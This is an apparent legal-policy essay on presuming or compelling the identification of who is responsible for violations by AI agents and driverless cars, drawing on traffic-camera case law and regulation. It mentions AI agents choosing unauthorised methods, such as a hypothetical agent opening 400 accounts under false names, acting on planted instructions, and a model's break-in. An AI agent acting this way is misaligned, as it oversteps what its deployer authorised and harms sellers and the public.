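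The order applies only to McFadden's case. Gene Nichols, a defence lawyer quoted in News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law*, said the order would change enforcement around Jacksonville only if a district court of appeal upheld it or a higher court issued a statewide ruling. McFadden's lawyer, Bret Lusskin, expected any appeal to go to the Fourth District Court of Appeal and probably on to the Florida Supreme Court. The first appeal alone could take a year or more, so a statewide ruling may not come until 2027 or later.

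ABA Journal's *Lawyer Wins Constitutional Challenge to Red-Light Ticket* reports that a judge in Pasco County, Florida, had earlier accepted much the same argument from Thomas Filippone, a lawyer contesting his own $158 fine. That decision did not end camera enforcement in the state either.

Local governments reacted to DeLuca's order in opposite ways. Okaloosa County banned red-light and school-zone speed cameras on its roads (Get The Coast, *Okaloosa Commissioners ban red light, speed cameras on county roads*). The chairman, Trey Goodwin, called the order "well reasoned and well written". The ban may have little practical effect, because the only two red-light cameras in the county belong to the city of Crestview and stand on a state road. In June, Orange County's commissioners voted unanimously to keep their cameras for another ten years (Lindsay, 2026, *Orange County votes unanimously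 to keep red light cameras for 10 years*).

Other challenges to Florida's cameras were going badly by August 2026. WPTV's *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks* covers three cases brought by Gino Moreno, a Miami lawyer, over $225 fines for passing stopped school buses. Moreno argued that drivers were fined before there was a proper way to contest the fines. A judge dismissed the federal case in Polk County, a revised complaint was pending in Miami-Dade, and Stanley Shultz, a client in Hillsborough County, was waiting to learn whether his case could go ahead.

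Shultz had a fairly strong complaint. The video showed that the bus's warning lights never flashed, and state law required a local hearing officer to hear the appeal, but a judge in Tallahassee heard it and upheld the fine. *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed* (LaGrone, 2026) reports that in November a judge refused to dismiss the Hillsborough suit. Shultz is now asking to represent other drivers in a class action.

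Drivers had also won some cases by arguing that the state had never approved the radar in school-zone cameras. WPTV's *Are Florida school speed zone cameras operating illegally* describes one case where a Broward County hearing officer dismissed a ticket for driving at 42 mph in a 30 mph zone. But by August, judges were starting to accept the state's claim that the radar was exempt from approval. WFTV's *Judge clears path for school zone speed cameras in Osceola County* reports that a judge found the cameras' placement legal but threw out tickets because of unanswered questions about approval.

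All these disputes concern hearings, equipment or the location of cameras, not whether the law may presume that the owner was driving. The setbacks are therefore little help in predicting how an appeal court would treat DeLuca's order.

### Does running an agent authorise what it does?

If the authority in the invented ticket case proves that the agent ran on the resale firm's account, it is reasonable to infer that the firm set the agent to work, because somebody had to open the account, pay for the service and give the agent a task. The inference can be wrong, since an employee may have used the account for private gain or a thief may have stolen the password. But it is at least as strong as the inference that someone driving another person's car had the owner's consent.

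A firm that runs an AI agent gives it general authority, like permission to use a car. Opening 400 accounts under false names would need specific authority, which is closer to permission to speed. Under the reasoning in *Moline Acres*, a legislature could not presume that the firm gave specific authority just because it was running the agent.

A supporter of the presumption could object that an agent is different from someone who borrows a car. A borrower drives for their own purposes, and the owner gains nothing if they speed. An agent works towards a goal the deployer set, and the ticket firm stood to profit from every extra ticket. Someone who sets a goal also accepts some range of methods for reaching it, even if they never list them.

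This objection is strong when the goal leaves few lawful methods. Suppose the seller allows one ticket per customer and the firm, with no customers waiting, told its agent to get 400 tickets by morning. A court could well infer that the firm expected the agent to use false names. But that inference comes from the instruction and the seller's limit. The firm's use of an agent adds little. If the firm had told the same agent to "buy what you can within the seller's rules", the evidence would support the opposite conclusion.

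The incidents described earlier, from the fitness-class booking to the replay of the AISI attack, also suggest that agents can choose methods nobody authorised. These cases are too few to show how often this happens, and they attracted attention partly because the agents' conduct was surprising.

Researchers can measure how often owners drive their own cars by asking households. No comparable figure exists for how often deployers authorise their agents' unlawful acts, so a legislature that presumed they usually do would be guessing. A reliable estimate would need a sample of harmful acts by agents, with logs good enough to show who authorised each one.

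A deployer's later conduct can be much better evidence. Suppose the seller tells the firm on Monday about the 400 accounts, and the firm leaves the agent running with the same instructions. If the agent does the same thing on Friday, a court has good reason to infer that the firm accepted it. This is close to Minnesota's older rule for owners who "knowingly permit" a violation. A first notice is therefore useful even without a fine, because the firm can't later say that it didn't know.

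### Wording for a presumption about deployers

The American cases suggest that the result depends on both what the law presumes and what it requires of the deployer. Here are four possible rules for the ticket case, each of which would apply once the authority had proved that the agent ran on the firm's account:

| What the law presumes | Type of case and burden on the firm | Probable result in court |
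|---|---|---|
| The firm ordered the false names | Quasi-criminal, with $40,000 at stake; the firm must prove that it did not | Invalid, because the connection is weak and the burden of persuasion shifts |
| The firm ordered the false names | Civil, with a modest penalty; the firm must produce some evidence | Probably invalid, because the connection is still weak |
| The firm set the agent to work | Civil, with a modest penalty; the firm must produce some evidence | Probably valid |
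| The firm failed to take reasonable precautions | Civil, with a modest penalty; the firm must produce some evidence | Probably valid if ordinary precautions usually prevent such acts |

A legislature might write the third rule like this: "In a civil case, proof that an agent ran on a deployer's account establishes that the deployer set it to work, unless the deployer produces evidence that somebody else did. The presumption then ends, and the authority must prove the point." The second sentence matters because of *Tupper*. Without it, a court might read the rule as requiring the deployer to convince the judge that somebody else set the agent to work.

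If the firm does not respond, the court presumes that the firm set the agent to work. If the firm produces a log showing that an employee gave the agent its instructions that night, the presumption ends. The authority can still win by using other evidence to prove that the employee was working for the firm.

This rule would not make the firm liable by itself, because setting an agent to work is not an offence. The authority would also need either a law that makes deployers liable for certain acts by their agents or proof that the firm was careless. The presumption only saves the authority from proving something that is usually true, and the firm can easily dispute it when it isn't.

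The fourth rule would be more useful. It resembles the Mississippi railway law in *Turnipseed*. Train accidents are often connected with poor maintenance or bad driving, although an accident alone does not prove that the railway was careless, and the railway has the records. Similarly, an agent opening 400 accounts in one night suggests that nobody set a limit on new accounts. The firm could respond by producing its settings, its test results and the alerts it had set up. The authority would then have to convince the court that these precautions were inadequate.

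The connection is weaker for planted instructions and model faults, because a careful firm can suffer from either. The civil test requires only a rational connection, not a perfect one, but a legislature would have a better case if it limited the presumption to acts that a cheap, well-known precaution would normally stop. A limit on new accounts is one such precaution, but no equally simple setting stops an agent from writing a defamatory blog post.

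In *Tupper* the judges looked at how the proceeding worked and what the defendant could lose, so calling the case civil would not settle which rules apply. A legislature that wants the civil rules should avoid pleas and convictions and let the authority prove its case on the balance of probabilities. It should also be careful with penalties that resemble licence points. If three violations led to a ban on running agents, a court might treat each one as more serious than the fine alone would suggest.

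None of these cases sets a dollar limit for a modest penalty. The $40,000 penalty in the ticket example would be hard to defend as modest for a ten-person firm. A $1,000 cap on penalties for everything one agent does in a night would be safer, though it might not deter a firm that makes more than that from the tickets. The authority could still seek the full $40,000 if it proved the firm's responsibility without the presumption.

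A presumption this mild may also be too easy to defeat. If a bare denial counts as evidence, the firm can defeat the presumption by denying everything, much as a sworn statement ends a Minnesota camera case. The authority would then have to prove its case without the presumption. A legislature could require the firm to produce its logs and account records as well. A hobbyist who never kept logs should be able to answer in some other way, because otherwise an honest person might be unable to rebut the presumption. Minneapolis created that problem when it required owners to name a driver they might not remember.

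If the ticket firm produces a complete record that shows no order to use false names and no planted instruction, the model itself may be the cause, and the developer has most of the evidence about that. This is the main argument for proposals to apply a presumption to developers instead.

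## Can the owner be made to name the person responsible?

British police can ask a vehicle's keeper who was driving, so they don't have to presume it was the owner. A keeper who fails to answer commits a separate offence. The keeper is the person most likely to know, but a keeper who was speeding must either admit to driving or face a penalty for silence.

### The duty to answer

The police can use section 172 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* once they allege that a vehicle's driver has committed a traffic offence. The section covers speeding, most other driving offences, and manslaughter by a driver. "The person keeping the vehicle" must give whatever information about the driver's identity the police require. Anyone else has a lesser duty to pass on any information they have that may help identify the driver. A neighbour who saw a young man in a red cap get into the car would have to report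 that if asked, but would not have to find out who he was.

A vehicle's keeper who receives a written notice to name the driver has 28 days to reply. The maximum fine for not answering is £1,000, and the Sentencing Council's *Motoring offences appropriate for imposition of fine or discharge*, a guideline for courts in England and Wales, also lists six licence points. Speeding carries three to six points, so an individual rarely gains by staying silent.

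One reply can lead to another notice. The National Archives' *Louis Hardy Charlebois v Director of Public Prosecutions* recounts an earlier case about a speeding lorry. The registered keeper named the haulage firm that had hired the lorry, the firm named a driver, and the driver confirmed that he had been driving when the police wrote to him. The High Court allowed the prosecutor to use his answer as evidence.

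Courts have applied the duty strictly. In *Phiri v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2017), the High Court of Justice upheld the conviction of a university lecturer who had named another driver on the form and left the envelope in the post tray at work. It never reached the police. The judge held that the lecturer had a personal duty to reply and could not leave it to the post room. According to LCCSA's summary of *Christopher Angus Whiteside v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2011), a keeper can be guilty even without having seen the notice. Such keepers can still escape conviction by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to reply, but Whiteside failed to convince the magistrates.

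### Who counts as the keeper?

The High Court ruled in October 2025 that "the person keeping the vehicle" is whoever had day-to-day care and control of it at the time of the offence, who may not be the registered keeper. According to ICLR's summary, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Micura* (2025), somebody had towed a trailer in the outside lane of a motorway, and the police wrote to Micura, who had become the registered keeper only after that date. Micura gave the date of the change and denied having driven, but did not name the previous keeper and ignored later requests.

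The magistrates acquitted Micura, who they thought could not have found out who was driving, but Mrs Justice Lieven overturned the acquittal. Micura had not been keeping the vehicle at the time, so only the lesser duty applied, and that duty has no defence of reasonable diligence. Micura knew the previous keeper's name and had to give it, even if the police could have found it another way.

The ruling probably matters most for leased cars. A leasing company may be the registered keeper, but its customer has the car every day. On Lieven's reading the company would owe only the lesser duty, which it could meet by naming the customer. The customer would then have to name the driver.

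### An honest "I don't know"

A keeper has a defence if they prove that they did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. In *Atkinson v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2011), the owner of a motor scooter said that a possible buyer had taken it for a test drive without leaving a name. The magistrates convicted her because they thought she should have asked for one. The High Court disagreed. It held that the law imposes no general duty to know who is driving and that diligence counts only from the moment the police ask, by which time she could do nothing more to find out.

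A harder problem arises when a couple shares a car and neither knows who was driving. In January 2016 a camera in London recorded Lord Howard of Lympne's car at 37 mph in a 30 mph zone. He wrote on the form, "The driver was my wife or myself. We don't know which." A district judge convicted him because he had not given his wife's name and address. In *Lympne v Director of Public Prosecutions (includes Costs)* (2018), the High Court allowed his appeal. He was guilty of failing to identify the driver unless he had a defence, but the judge had never considered whether he had tried hard enough to find out who it was.

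Lord Justice Simon, who gave that judgment, advised keepers who don't know who was driving to explain promptly what they have done to find out. He also criticised the police form, which had no space for such an explanation. His review of earlier cases shows that the defence can succeed or fail. Dr Jones, whose medical practice ran six cars, wrote to say he could not tell who had been driving and offered to look at a photograph. The court thought the magistrates should have accepted his defence. In another case, Mr and Mrs Marshall each said the driver was one or the other of them, and the court upheld Mrs Marshall's conviction. It worried that couples could otherwise speed without being punished.

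### What a company has to show

A company that pleads ignorance must also prove that it kept no record of who drove the vehicle and that this was reasonable. A florist with one van and one driver might manage that, but a delivery firm with 40 drivers almost certainly could not. Casemine's *Atkinson v. Director of Public Prosecutions* notes that this rule also helped the scooter's owner win, because a special rule for companies would be redundant if every keeper had to prepare for questions in advance.

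Read literally, the defence covers a company that reasonably kept no record, but not one whose record is missing a page. A law for agents should avoid this gap, because a firm may have thousands of log entries but lack the one that shows who was responsible.

Courts can only fine a company, since it has no driving licence to put points on. *Tesla fined for failing to assist UK police over driving offences* (Moran, 2026) reports that Tesla's British leasing arm was convicted at least 18 times of not naming drivers between the start of 2024 and January 2026. The fines, costs and fees came to £20,686, or about £1,150 a case. The Alton Herald's *Police frustration as Tesla fail to identify 100mph A3 driver* reports that one of the drivers, whom police had clocked at nearly 100 mph, went unpunished.

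Answering a letter costs far less than £1,150, so these companies seem more likely to have overlooked their post than to have chosen to pay. But a small company might well choose to pay rather than name the driver if the driver were its own director and close to losing their licence. Section 172 deals with this by making a director or manager personally guilty if they consented to the company's offence or caused it by neglect. In Scotland, a company repeatedly ignored police notices until officers traced one of its directors to his home. He was fined £300 and given six penalty points, according to Safety Cameras Scotland's *Company director receives £300 fine and 6 penalty points* (2024).

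### O'Halloran, Francis and the right to silence

Two British keepers argued that section 172 forced them to incriminate themselves. A camera recorded Gerard O'Halloran's car at 69 mph in a temporary 40 mph zone. He admitted he was driving, then tried and failed to keep the admission out of his trial. The magistrates fined him £100 and gave him six penalty points. A camera recorded Idris Francis's car at 47 mph in a 30 mph zone. He refused to name the driver and received a £750 fine and three points for refusing.

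In *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights decided by 15 votes to two that the UK had not violated either man's right to a fair trial, which normally includes a right to silence. Until then, the court had found a violation every time a state had directly compelled a suspect to give information that might help convict them. It now said that direct compulsion did not always violate the right, and that whether it did depended on the kind and degree of compulsion, the safeguards, and how prosecutors used the information.

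The threat of a fine was direct compulsion, but the judges thought the compulsion was limited. People who choose to keep a car know that it can cause serious injury and that the law regulates it, and they can be taken to have accepted some duties in return. The police could ask only who was driving, whereas suspects in an earlier Irish case had faced prison unless they gave a full account of their movements.

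The diligence defence was a safeguard. It meant that nobody had to guess who was driving, so the judges saw little risk of false admissions. O'Halloran's admission proved only that he was driving, and the prosecutor still had to prove the speeding beyond reasonable doubt. Francis's refusal to answer was itself the offence, so nobody used his silence as evidence that he had been speeding.

Judge Pavlovschi, dissenting, thought that admitting to driving a car already photographed at an illegal speed amounted to a confession. He also found it illogical to give speeding drivers less protection than suspected murderers, and objected that the penalty for silence matched the penalty for speeding. His point about confession is strong. The driver's identity may be only one element of the offence, but in O'Halloran's case it was the only one the police could not prove for themselves.

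Judge Myjer, the other dissenter, pointed out that some European countries presume that the owner was driving and let the owner rebut it. He thought such a rule would serve the same purpose without punishing silence. American judges have been much more troubled by such presumptions, so a legislature can't assume that the milder rule in one legal system will be safer in another.

The same court applied its reasoning again in *Lückhof and Spanner v. Austria* (2008) and found no violation. The authorities had fined Burkhard Lückhof even though he told them that he was on holiday with friends that day and could not remember who drove.

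### American affidavits and the Fifth Amendment

American camera laws more often use an affidavit of non-responsibility, a sworn statement by an owner who was not driving. Some, like Minnesota's, accept a bare denial, while others require the driver's name. The affidavit lets the owner avoid the fine, and unlike under section 172, an owner who stays silent commits no further offence. An affidavit clause can still cause legal problems if a court reads it as making owners prove their innocence, as happened in St. Louis.

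The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a law that required drivers in an accident to stop and give their names and addresses. Byers had allegedly caused an accident by overtaking dangerously and then failed to stop. The Court sided with California by five votes to four, but no majority agreed on the reasons.

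Chief Justice Burger and three others wrote that the law applied to all drivers, not to a group already under suspicion, that most accidents lead to no criminal charge, and that a name and address are neutral facts. Justice Harlan, who cast the fifth vote, accepted that Byers faced a real risk of incriminating himself. He upheld the law because it served a purpose other than prosecution, depended on drivers reporting themselves, and required little of them. A dissenting justice argued, in the opinion reproduced in Cetient's *California v. Byers*, that the driver's name would have given the state an essential element of its case about the overtaking.

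*Byers* therefore gives uncertain support to an American version of section 172. California's law mainly helped people settle claims for damage, whereas a section 172 notice is used to find out who committed an alleged offence. Harlan might have voted the other way on a law like section 172. A civil penalty would be easier to defend, because the Fifth Amendment mainly concerns criminal charges.

Companies have no such protection. Randy Braswell was the sole shareholder of one company and ran another through it, and a grand jury demanded both companies' records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that he had to produce them even if they incriminated him personally. Prosecutors could not tell a jury that Braswell had handed over the records, but they could use what was in them. If he had run the business in his own name, he could have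 argued that producing the records was a kind of testimony. Appeal courts disagree about whether former employees can refuse to produce company records, as *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025) explains.

An American law could therefore require the ten-person ticket firm to hand over an agent's logs if the firm is a company. A hobbyist, or a reseller trading in their own name, would have a better argument for refusing. If a hosting company holds a copy of the logs, the authority could ask the host instead, without compelling the customer to do anything.

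### A duty to be able to answer

Atkinson's defence worked because British law does not require an individual to prepare for a police request. Western Australia requires everyone responsible for a vehicle to take reasonable steps to be able to identify its driver later, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Duty to identify offending driver or person in charge of vehicle*. Failing to do so is an offence even if the owner had nothing to do with the driving. The notice lists penalties of A$1,200 for an individual's first offence, A$2,400 for later ones and A$5,000 for a company.

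The government says a log book may not be enough, because drivers can forget to fill it in. It suggests keeping the keys locked up until somebody has recorded who is taking the vehicle, every time. That is realistic for a company with a fleet manager, but it is hard to imagine a family doing it.

For camera offences, the state sends a company a notice showing twice the normal penalty, for example $400 for a $200 fine. If the company names the driver by the deadline, the driver owes $200. Otherwise the company owes $400. An individual who doesn't reply within 28 days owes the ordinary fine, because the law presumes that he or she was driving. The doubling gives a company a reason to name the driver even when it would have been willing to pay the driver's fine.

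Austria's Motor Vehicles Act, quoted in the *Lückhof* judgment, goes further by requiring any registered keeper to keep records if they could not otherwise say who was driving. A keeper who can't name the driver must name somebody who can. Austria's constitutional court twice struck down earlier versions because they forced suspects to incriminate themselves, and parliament responded by giving the key sentence constitutional rank. Few legislatures could do the same for AI agents, so most would have to design a duty that courts will accept.

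### A naming duty for deployers

An equivalent for agents might read: "Where an agent appears to have done an act for which the law sets a penalty, the person who had day-to-day control of the agent must state, within 28 days of a written request, who set its task, and must supply the records of that task. Anyone else must supply any information they hold that may help identify who set the task."

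Under the reasoning in *Micura*, the person with day-to-day control would usually be the deployer, whatever name is on the account or register. In the ticket case, the authority might know only that the purchases came from a hosting company's computers. The host would have the lesser duty and would name the firm, which would then have to say who set the task. But control of an agent is more divided than control of a car. The provider may have changed the software that same evening, so it should also have to report what it changed.

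The firm might point to any of several people or companies:

| Whom the firm might name | Records that would support it | What the authority would do next |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | The sign-in record and the instruction | Ask the employee, and find out whether the task was part of the job |
| A customer the firm was working for | The customer's order and the permissions that came with it | Send the customer a request |
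| The provider | The time and content of any change to the service | Ask the provider for its own change records |
| The developer | The model version, and a log with no order to use false names | Ask the developer for test results and reports of similar behaviour |
| An unknown intruder | The planted text or an unfamiliar sign-in, and a prompt report | Look for the intruder and check the firm's precautions |

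To support these answers, the log should include what the agent did, every page or message it read before the act, and every instruction, with its time and the account it came from. It should also record what the agent had permission to do and which model version was running. Standing instructions need an edit history, which would have helped in the matplotlib case.

With such a log, a deployer would not have to rely on memory as the Howards did. But a sign-in record shows whose password was used, and someone else may have been at the keyboard. It also can't show whether the employee's manager had quietly approved the purchases.

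### How much to ask for

The European court accepted section 172 partly because it requires an answer to only one short question. A demand for everything an agent did in the past year would be much closer to the broad demands for documents that the court had rejected in tax and customs cases. Prosecutors have more freedom with material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as a breath sample, and automatic logs may well qualify. Even so, it would be safer to limit the request to the task in question and the few hours around it.

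The court also reasoned that people who keep cars have accepted a system of rules. That is less true of someone who downloads a shopping agent. A registration scheme would strengthen the argument, because deployers would learn about the duty when they signed up.

The penalty for not answering is harder to set. The European court would accept a $1,000 fine as moderate, but the ticket firm would pay it to avoid a $40,000 penalty. Doubling the original penalty, as Western Australia does, would make the fine $80,000, which is not moderate for a firm of ten people. A fine equal to the original penalty would remove most of the gain from staying silent, but Judge Pavlovschi objected to that when the sums were much smaller. The Sentencing Council tells courts that offending should not be cheaper than complying, and that seems the better principle for companies, whose right to silence is weaker or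 absent. A lower maximum would be easier to defend for individuals.

### How long to keep the records

After a speed camera records a suspected speeding offence, police normally have 14 days to warn the driver or registered keeper of a possible prosecution, as Counsel's *R v Pledge* notes in connection with dangerous driving. The keeper therefore usually hears about the journey while it is still fairly recent.

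Harm by agents can take months to surface. Anthropic didn't discover a January 2026 break-in by one of its models until August, even though it had the transcripts. If the law had let it delete them after six months, the break-in might never have been discovered. Twelve months would be a more sensible minimum for keeping transcripts, and a deployer who receives a request should have to stop any automatic deletion at once.

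Text logs are cheap to store. If the ticket firm's agent takes 2,000 steps a night and each leaves 10 kilobytes of text, a year's log comes to about 7.3 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Screenshots would take more space. Privacy is a bigger concern than storage, because the log of a personal agent may contain the owner's medical searches, messages and bank details. The law could let the deployer remove passwords and card numbers, and keep the rest sealed unless an authority asks about a particular task.

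A dishonest deployer can edit a log stored on its own computer, so a provider that hosts agents should keep a copy by default. Hobbyists who run agents at home have no host to keep one. It would be reasonable to expect them to leave their software's built-in logging on, but not to build a logging system themselves.

### When the deployer cannot tell

A rule like the one in *Atkinson* would be a mistake here. If diligence counted only from the date of the request, a deployer could delete its logs every morning and truthfully say that it couldn't find out who was responsible. The British rule for companies is a better starting point, because a firm that can't answer has to justify its lack of records.

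Suppose the ticket firm kept a full log, gave it to the authority within 28 days and still can't say why the agent used false names. It has done what the duty requires and should owe nothing for failing to name anyone. If it had instead turned logging off to save money, it should have no defence. If the host lost three hours of records in a power failure, the firm should have a defence, provided it can show the failure happened.

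Whether the firm owes the $40,000 penalty for the purchases is a separate question. A firm can answer honestly and still be liable under a rule that makes deployers pay, just as a car's keeper in Britain who admits to driving still gets the speeding fine. This separation makes honesty less risky, since "we don't know" would neither prove the firm's guilt nor automatically end the case.

### Naming software, or somebody out of reach

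Nomination works only if whoever is named can receive a letter, dispute the charge and pay. Software can do none of this, so a deployer can't nominate the model. The deployer may still be right that the model did it, as the replays of the AISI incident suggest, but if naming the model were enough, nearly every deployer would name it.

The answer should still have some effect. A model version and a clean log would give the authority grounds to send the developer a separate request, much as the police moved from the lorry's keeper to the haulage firm. The deployer should leave the case only if the developer accepts responsibility or a court finds against the developer. That would be hard on a careful deployer whose developer denies everything, so the developer should have to produce its records too.

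Naming a person abroad creates a similar gap. A keeper who truthfully names a cousin in another country has complied with section 172, even if the police can never fine the cousin. The public loses little when the penalty is a speeding fine. In the ticket case, an employee who had moved overseas could take the blame, and nobody would ever collect the $40,000 penalty. One solution is the rule in Minnesota's work-zone law that the owner normally stays liable until a court convicts someone else.

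That rule seems fair where the firm chose the person and gave them access, as with an employee or a customer. It would be harsh where a stranger planted an instruction, because the firm did not choose the stranger and no court is likely to convict them. In Western Australia, the owner of a stolen vehicle can answer with the police report number. Similarly, a firm could answer with the planted text and proof that it reported the intrusion promptly after discovering it. The authority could then drop the penalty unless it showed that the firm had left out an ordinary precaution, such as a limit on new accounts.

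## Who gets the ticket when the car has no driver?

Early on 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a car for an illegal U-turn and found nobody behind the wheel. The car was a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The officers contacted Waymo but wrote no ticket. A police sergeant told Newsday (2025) that they could cite only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, although they could leave a parking ticket on any vehicle. Requiring Waymo to name the driver would not have helped, because there was no driver.

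When a car's owner is liable for parking fines, it matters little that the car has no driver. San Francisco gave Waymo's cars 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by 19 July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines came to nearly $1 million, or about $120 each.

Owners can also be liable for some moving violations. In a California city that has opted into the state's new red-light camera scheme, Waymo should have to pay $100 if a camera records one of its robotaxis running a red light. A police officer who saw the same violation would have nobody to cite. The police in San Bruno knew which company to contact, but California law defined the offence in terms of a human driver.

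### A notice without a fine

California's legislature had already partly answered this question in 2024 with AB 1777. Since 1 July 2026, the law has allowed police officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer. California's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that installs its driving system in another company's car, so Waymo receives the notice even if Jaguar built the vehicle.

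California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, sets the rules in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. An officer who sees a violation writes a notice recording what the car did, when and where it happened, the plate number, and that the driving system was on. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers. The officer may also tell the company's remote staff that a notice is coming, according to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

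The company has 72 hours from receiving the notice to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. If the officer did not stop the car, the officer must send copies to both the company and the DMV. After a stop, the DMV depends on the company to pass the notice on. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, points out that police have no clear way to check that the company has done so. A company that hid a notice could lose its permit if the DMV found out.

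The notice carries no fine or points, and according to the briefing, it is unclear what the DMV would do after receiving one. Under California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says police can "cite" companies for moving violations, which makes the notice sound more like a ticket than it is.

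Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, objected to this difference as unequal enforcement, because a human driver can face a citation or even a criminal charge for the same act. The union has an interest in slowing robotaxis, but it describes the difference correctly.

After a notice, the DMV may still demand information about the software version, the causes of the violation, the car's speed and steering commands, and every other incident of the same type. Traffic courts don't ask human drivers for a list of similar mistakes. When software runs a whole fleet, that list may be more useful than a fine because it can show whether the car made an isolated error or has a fault that will recur.

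How well the notice has worked since July is hard to judge because Section 38752 does not require the DMV to publish how many notices officers issue. The DMV collects each company's mileage every quarter, so it could calculate notices per million miles, but that rate would partly measure how often police were watching.

### States that name an operator

Other states solved the San Bruno problem by deciding in advance who counts as the driver. A 2017 Texas law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, even if the owner was not in the car. The rule applied only to compliance with traffic law, so it did not settle who should compensate an injured person. In 2025 the legislature also required companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially.

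Arizona's governor took a similar approach in a 2018 executive order. Before putting a fully driverless car on the road, a company had to acknowledge in writing that the car could obey traffic law and that the company might be cited if it didn't. According to Jalopnik, police in both states can now cite robotaxis or give a warning instead, as they can with a human driver.

The Texas wording is clear enough for Waymo, which owns both the cars and the software. It would be less clear for a family that bought a self-driving car, because they might only have a licence to use the software. A court would have to decide whether the family counted as the owner of the driving system. If so, they would be liable for the driving of software they could not inspect or change.

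Oklahoma has gone further and made the computer itself responsible, according to *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* by Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. Koopman calls this laughable because a computer is not a legal person. Treating software as the driver can be a harmless way to satisfy rules that assume every car has a driver, but it leaves nobody to fine.

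### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a car goes on the road. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or the software company, which has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle keeps meeting that test.

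The Act treats journeys differently depending on whether a person sits where they could take over the controls. It calls this person the "user in charge". While the car is driving itself, the user in charge cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from how it drives, such as speeding. They must still make sure the car is insured and any children are wearing seat belts. If the car asks them to take over, the immunity ends once the time allowed for the handover has passed.

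Other journeys have no user in charge, because the car is empty or carries only passengers. These need a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. A robotaxi company might be both the authorised entity for the software and the licensed operator for the service.

If a self-driving car does something that would be a traffic offence for a human driver, the regulator can order the company to fix the problem or put right the harm, impose a financial penalty on it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A court doesn't first have to decide that a human drove badly.

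Companies must also supply information to the regulator, which can demand documents and interview staff. A company that gives false safety information or withholds it can commit a crime. The offence is more serious if this leads to death or serious injury, and the company's nominated manager can be personally liable. This resembles the duty on British vehicle keepers to name a driver, except that the company has to choose the responsible manager before anything goes wrong.

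Special inspectors can also investigate incidents to learn how to prevent similar ones, without assigning blame. Aviation has long used this kind of inquiry. It gives engineers a reason to be candid, which a prosecution would not.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026, so there is no record yet of how the penalties or the immunity work in practice.

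| Place | Who answers for a driverless car's moving violation | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer | Send a notice with no fine; restrict or withdraw the permit |
| Texas | The owner of the driving system | Issue a citation; suspend the state authorisation |
| Arizona | The company testing or operating the car | Issue a citation |
| Oklahoma | The driving system itself, by Koopman's account | Unclear, because software cannot pay |
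| Britain, once the Act is in force | The authorised entity or the licensed operator | Impose a penalty; order a remedy; suspend or withdraw permission |

### Waymo loses the freeways

California's DMV showed in November 2026 that it could act against a company without issuing tickets. Three Waymo cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. From 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways without a human driver, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

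Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo emphasised that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars hit nothing. A rule that only made Waymo pay for losses would therefore have done nothing about those cars, even though the construction workers had been in danger.

A ticket would also have been a poor remedy. The whole fleet runs the same software, so if one car handles construction closures badly, the others probably do too. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If police had instead cited the three cars near Burlingame separately, the company would have owed three fines, and the rest of the fleet could have kept driving on freeways.

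Licence points don't work well for fleets either. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the Assembly briefing. About 5,000 people driving 12,000 miles each would cover that distance in a year. California can suspend a human driver's licence after four points in 12 months, and a fleet that counted as one driver would soon reach that total even if it drove very well. So a regulator has to look at the fleet's rate of violations and whether the same kind keeps happening.

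The DMV had only recently gained the power to take such a limited step. Under its 2018 rules, it could suspend or revoke a company's permit but could not order anything milder. When robotaxis run by Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency crews in 2023, the DMV had to negotiate with Cruise to get it to agree to halve its fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked the person into its path. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never got the permit back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

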